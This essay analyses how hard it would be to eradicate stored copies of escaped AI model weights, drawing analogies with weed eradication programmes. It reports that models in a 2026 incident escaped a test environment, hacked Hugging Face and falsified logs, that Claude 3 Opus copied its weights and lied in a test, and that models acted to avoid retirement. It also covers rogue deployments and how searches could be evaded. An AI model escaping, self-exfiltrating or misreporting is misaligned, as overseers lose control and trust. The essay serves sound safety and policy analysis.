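Seeds in the soil germinate at some rough yearly rate, but a stored copy of AI weights has no such rate because it runs only when its keeper runs it. The keeper may never do so, in which case the copy harms nobody, or may do so the day after the search for copies ends.

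Germination uses up a seed, but running a model leaves the file intact, so methods like the false hosts and trap crops used against witchweed and nematodes would not work on stored copies. If investigators tricked someone into running a copy, they might learn where it was, but they would still have to delete it. The only ways to reduce the number of usable copies are to delete them, destroy their encryption keys or let the drives fail.

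### Copies that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. These open-weight models are not rogue AIs in themselves, but they show what happens when copies leave the developer's control. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on such models, nobody can recall them after release, and users can bypass their safeguards by training them further. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy, made a similar point in 2024. A hosting site can take the weights down, but people who have already downloaded them can keep sharing them.

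Even if a campaign destroyed 99.9 per cent of 100,000 downloaded copies of a model, a hundred would remain, and the owner of any one could put it back online the same day. The last Siam weed plant in a district, by contrast, would need at least four months to mature and set seed.

New models add to the problem. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (May 2026) cited an estimate from the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned, that open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, destroying every copy of a dangerous closed model might gain only about a year before people could download something with similar abilities. Another developer's model of equal ability might be much safer or more dangerous, though, because a rogue AI's goals and habits come from its own training.

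Governments have limited means of slowing this supply. MacCarthy wrote in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (August 2026) that the US government's voluntary safety reviews apparently left out open-weight models, including capable Chinese ones that American companies use widely. Little was public about the reviews, so the exclusion may have been narrower than it seemed.

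Eradication makes sense only where the target is unlikely to come back from outside, and an open-weight model fails this condition from the start. Eradication is realistic only for weights that a developer has kept private or that have escaped to a few places.

### What a quiet year would prove

The cost formula for weed surveys shows how long responders might have to wait for a stored copy. It uses *s*, the chance that the target survives the year, and *e*, the chance that someone notices it if it survives. Someone could notice a copy of the weights because it is running or because a search finds the file.

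Suppose that someone maintains the copy, so *s* is 1, that *e* is 0.02, and that a wrong declaration costs 1,000 times as much as a year of searching. The copy then has a 98 per cent chance of surviving unnoticed each year, and the expected cost is lowest if searching stops after about 149 years.

The formula assumes that a copy definitely exists at the start. If responders thought the chance was only 50%, the best wait would be about 34 years shorter. The table compares the copy with the weeds from the earlier examples, using the same cost ratio. The last column assumes a 50% chance that the target is present at the start and gives the chance that it is still there after 12 years in which nobody has noticed it. South Australia required the same period for broomrape.

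| Target | *s* | *e* | Best wait | Chance it remains after 12 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weed that crews find easily | 0.75 | 0.4 | 8 years | Under 0.01% |
| Weed that crews often miss | 0.75 | 0.1 | 15 years | 0.5% |
| Weights on an unattended drive | 0.9 | 0.02 | 38 years | 12% |
| Weights that someone maintains | 1 | 0.02 | 149 years | 44% |

Twelve years without a detection all but rule out the first weed, but they lower the chance that a maintained copy exists only from 50 per cent to about 44. Finding nothing is more informative about seeds because a seed bank cannot stay the same for long. Its seeds either die or emerge where crews can find them, while a maintained copy can stay intact without producing anything to detect.

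The unattended drive is as hard to notice as the maintained copy, but after 12 years the chance that it remains falls to 12 per cent. Nearly all of that drop is due to the likelihood that the drive has failed, since the chance would fall to 14 per cent even with no searching.

For a maintained copy, searching better helps far more than waiting longer. Raising *e* from 0.02 to 0.1 cuts the best wait from 149 years to 44, and raising *e* to 0.4 cuts the wait to 12. If *e* is below about 0.001, the best choice under the formula is to stop at once, as it is for weeds that crews almost never see, even though the copy would probably still exist.

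The damage from a mistake also matters more here than it does for weeds. Making it ten times larger adds 114 years for the maintained copy, compared with about three for the weed that crews find easily. A rough guess at the damage would therefore be nearly useless, even if someone knew *e*.

The value of *e* is also unlikely to stay constant. Unlike seeds, a person hiding a copy or a rogue AI still running somewhere can read a programme's rules and respond to them. If responders announced that they would stop after 12 quiet years, the keeper could wait for 13, so those 12 years would provide almost no evidence about whether a copy existed. Irregular searches with no announced end would be harder to plan around, but they would also be harder to fund, and the broomrape programme had difficulty with funding even with a published timetable.

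### Whether a rogue AI could survive a shutdown

The best recent evidence on running systems is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR, an organisation that assesses what AI systems can do on their own, access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them.

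METR concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against security and monitoring. A company determined to shut one down in early 2026 would probably have succeeded, but METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. The companies could withdraw silently before approving the release of their information, so METR's report is weaker as a public check than as a technical assessment.

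By August, one of METR's researchers was more worried. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) gave a personal view that within six months the most advanced agents would probably be able to maintain a hidden, persistent rogue deployment inside an AI company. Cotra made this forecast just after spending weeks investigating a serious incident, and nobody has yet observed such a deployment.

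Both judgements concern agents that are running. A small rogue deployment could be easy to stop and still leave a copy of its weights behind, just as broomrape plants are easy to kill after they have shed their seed. Some evidence suggests that models might try to leave a copy. *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026) describes a test by Apollo Research in which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus copied what it believed were its own weights to another server, then lied about it. The researchers had strongly instructed the models to pursue a goal, so the result shows what a model may do under pressure rather than how often one would do it unprompted.

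Many proposals for stopping a rogue AI would leave stored copies intact. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as relatively straightforward if the AI is confined to data centres, and much harder if it has spread to personal computers. For the harder case, the paper suggests research into last resorts such as shutting down parts of the electrical grid. A power cut would stop running copies, but the weights would still be on the drives when power returned.

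*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* attributes to Vermeer (2025) the idea of a "digital vermin" program that would spread quickly and compete with the rogue AI for resources. This competition would not affect a stored file, which uses no processing power. Vermeer also proposes a hunter AI that seeks out and destroys the rogue one. A hunter could delete stored files on any system it could enter. But responders might then have two AIs to eradicate, because the hunter would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target, according to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*.

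*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US Congress on 23 July 2026. The bill would require large developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. That would help with models on the developers' own computers, but developers can't shut down copies stored on other people's drives.

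### The weights behind the Hugging Face incident

Earlier that month, in the incident that Lieu and Moran cited, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The models were trying to cheat on the test, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Nolan that they had not deviated from their basic goal of completing it. That goal gave them no obvious reason to smuggle out their own weights.

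Even so, the incident shows how hard it is to clean up while the weights remain in use. In early July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised an internal service. It took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again. OpenAI notes in its technical report that the research model had been in training during the earlier period of unauthorised activity. The clean-up removed what the agents had built, but the model OpenAI restarted had the same tendencies as before, which a weed manager would call a reversion.

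OpenAI connected its models to the break-in on 20 July. By 23 July it had locked down the weights of that family of models and believed it had shut down every use of them. On 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint, or saved version of the weights, which it had missed, perhaps because it was little used. The delay was short and apparently did no harm, but OpenAI had missed the checkpoint even though it was searching its own systems with help from outside experts.

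Deleting a file at a known location is much easier than killing seeds in a known paddock. An investigator with full access can check an entire drive, whereas PIRSA would have had to process tonnes of soil to find a single broomrape seed. The difficulty is finding every copy of the weights, because backups and forgotten copies may be anywhere. In this respect, weights are more like Siam weed, whose limits nobody could find, than like broomrape seeds under a mapped plant.

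OpenAI quarantined the weights. In a July update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) reported that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. According to the technical report, the company moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 26 August, also describes the weights as quarantined and promises tighter control over access to weights in general. OpenAI does not say in any of these accounts that it deleted them.

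OpenAI also does not say in the technical report whether any copy of the weights left its systems. The report lists in detail the data that agents took from Hugging Face, so the investigators would probably have mentioned stolen weights if they had found any. But readers cannot tell how thoroughly anyone looked, just as they cannot judge a survey that found no plants if there is no record of where the surveyors walked.

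The blog post *…but have the weights left the server?* argues that OpenAI should have to show that no copy is running elsewhere, as should every developer after an escape. It concedes that a surviving copy does not seem very likely, but objects that everyone treated the incident as over without asking whether one existed. The demand is reasonable because checking soon after an escape, while records are fresh and there has been little time to make further copies, takes far less work than searching for decades.

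Outside investigators did not settle the matter. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's key findings, but the company has not said whether these included the location of the weights. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also studied the agents' behaviour. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their remit did not include the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure or the company's remediation.

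Any proof that the weights stayed where they were would rest largely on logs, and the agents had tried to falsify some of their own records. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Cotra, one of the three investigators, found false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined. These were small and fairly obvious, but Cotra could not rule out more successful tampering after 13 July. Network traffic records that agents cannot alter would be better evidence.

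In September, OpenAI's status page, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, still described the incident as the most severe activity of its kind that the company had identified. Nolan points out that OpenAI could at least identify the model responsible and control access to it. A model that nobody could locate or shut off would be a different and harder problem.

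### Why an old copy may matter less

A stored copy may become less dangerous over time even if the file never decays. A model that can break into today's computers may achieve little against those of 2040. In an open letter, Microsoft (2026) argued that defenders need models with capabilities comparable to those of attackers, and that open weights allow many teams to find and fix vulnerabilities. If defences keep improving in this way, an old model should be able to do less damage.

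In the cost formula, shrinking damage has the same effect as decaying seeds. If the potential damage from the maintained copy falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait drops from 149 years to 38, the same as for the unattended drive. If the damage halves every year, the best wait is nine years. A programme might therefore declare success because the AI had become harmless, without showing that it was gone, which is closer to controlling a weed than to eradicating it.

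However, nobody knows how fast the potential damage would fall, and it might not fall at all, because many organisations are slow to repair old weaknesses. The keeper could also train the model further or connect it to newer tools, whereas a seed gains no new abilities during 20 years in the soil. If the potential damage grew by 3 per cent a year, this would more than offset the 2 per cent chance of discovery, and waiting would not reduce the expected loss. OpenAI also expects many other models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities of its July models soon, so one old copy may add little to a danger that is by then widespread.

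A large model also needs scarce hardware. A reader of *…but have the weights left the server?* replied that an escaped model would have to spread itself over many ordinary machines, because anyone with more than 100 gigabytes of the fast memory such models need would probably notice something using it all. This is a good reason to doubt that a large rogue AI could run unnoticed for years on stolen computers, and it would raise *e* for any copy that runs often.

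A stored copy of an AI model's weights is harder to rule out than a running one. Someone can keep the weights on an ordinary drive until suitable hardware becomes cheap. They could also rent computers openly to run the model, and the rental company might see nothing unusual. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* considers a case in which many copies run on consumer machines, and concludes that tracking them down could be "effectively impossible".

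The July incident gives a rough idea of how quickly people notice even very active systems. By Cotra's count, about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which detected and stopped them within days. This supports the view that heavy use attracts attention. But OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own models until 20 July, 12 days after the models reached the internet. Investigators would have far less to notice if the weights were in a file that nobody was running.

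Responders can also search for the file. Software can compute a fingerprint from a file's contents and compare it with the fingerprints of known weights, so a cloud company could in principle check everything its customers store. No weed programme has a test this good. However, the fingerprint test finds only exact copies, because encrypting the weights or training the model further changes the fingerprint. Responders also cannot remotely scan a drive that is not connected to anything, and no government has the legal powers to search private computers in every country.

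These limits suggest searching the computers of the developer, its partners and the large cloud companies, where searches work best, as soon as possible after an escape. Finding nothing would make it much less likely that a copy was on those computers, but would barely change the likelihood that one was on a drive in somebody's house.

### Whether to keep retired models

Some copies survive because developers want to keep them. In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases, and of every model it uses significantly in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Haggstrom gives the reasons for doing this in *On model weight preservation*. Some users are attached to old models, and researchers need them for comparison. A model that expects retirement may also behave dangerously to avoid it, as models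 have done in simulated tests, and a promise of preservation might remove the motive. If AI systems can have welfare, deleting one might also wrong it.

Haggstrom accepts that these reasons together make a considerable case but rejects the one about dangerous behaviour, arguing that a developer should never have deployed an AI if it needs a policy to avoid provoking it. Haggstrom's main objection is that a model may turn out after release to have extremely dangerous abilities, such as designing biological weapons. Tests before release cannot rule this out, because users often discover new abilities months later. Outsiders might then steal the preserved weights, or an AI might smuggle them out, so Haggstrom argues that the developer should be free to destroy them.

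Weed scientists also keep live seeds of the plants they are trying to eradicate, because they can only learn how long the seeds last by storing or burying some. Preserving a dangerous model can be justified in the same way, since investigators may need to run it to learn why it misbehaved. But the broomrape seeds in PIRSA's bottles added very little to the millions already in the paddocks. If a developer holds the only copy of a dangerous model, that copy accounts for the entire risk of its return.

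One of Haggstrom's readers suggested a compromise: the developer would keep the weights offline in a secure facility for researchers to study, then delete them on a fixed date. If the chance of theft or escape were 1 per cent a year, the risk would be 26 per cent over 30 years and about 5 per cent over five. Researchers would probably learn most of what they can from the model in those first few years. OpenAI's quarantine resembles the first half of this plan, but the company has announced no date for deletion. Its technical report sets conditions for bringing models back into use, which suggests that the company has not ruled out running some of them again.
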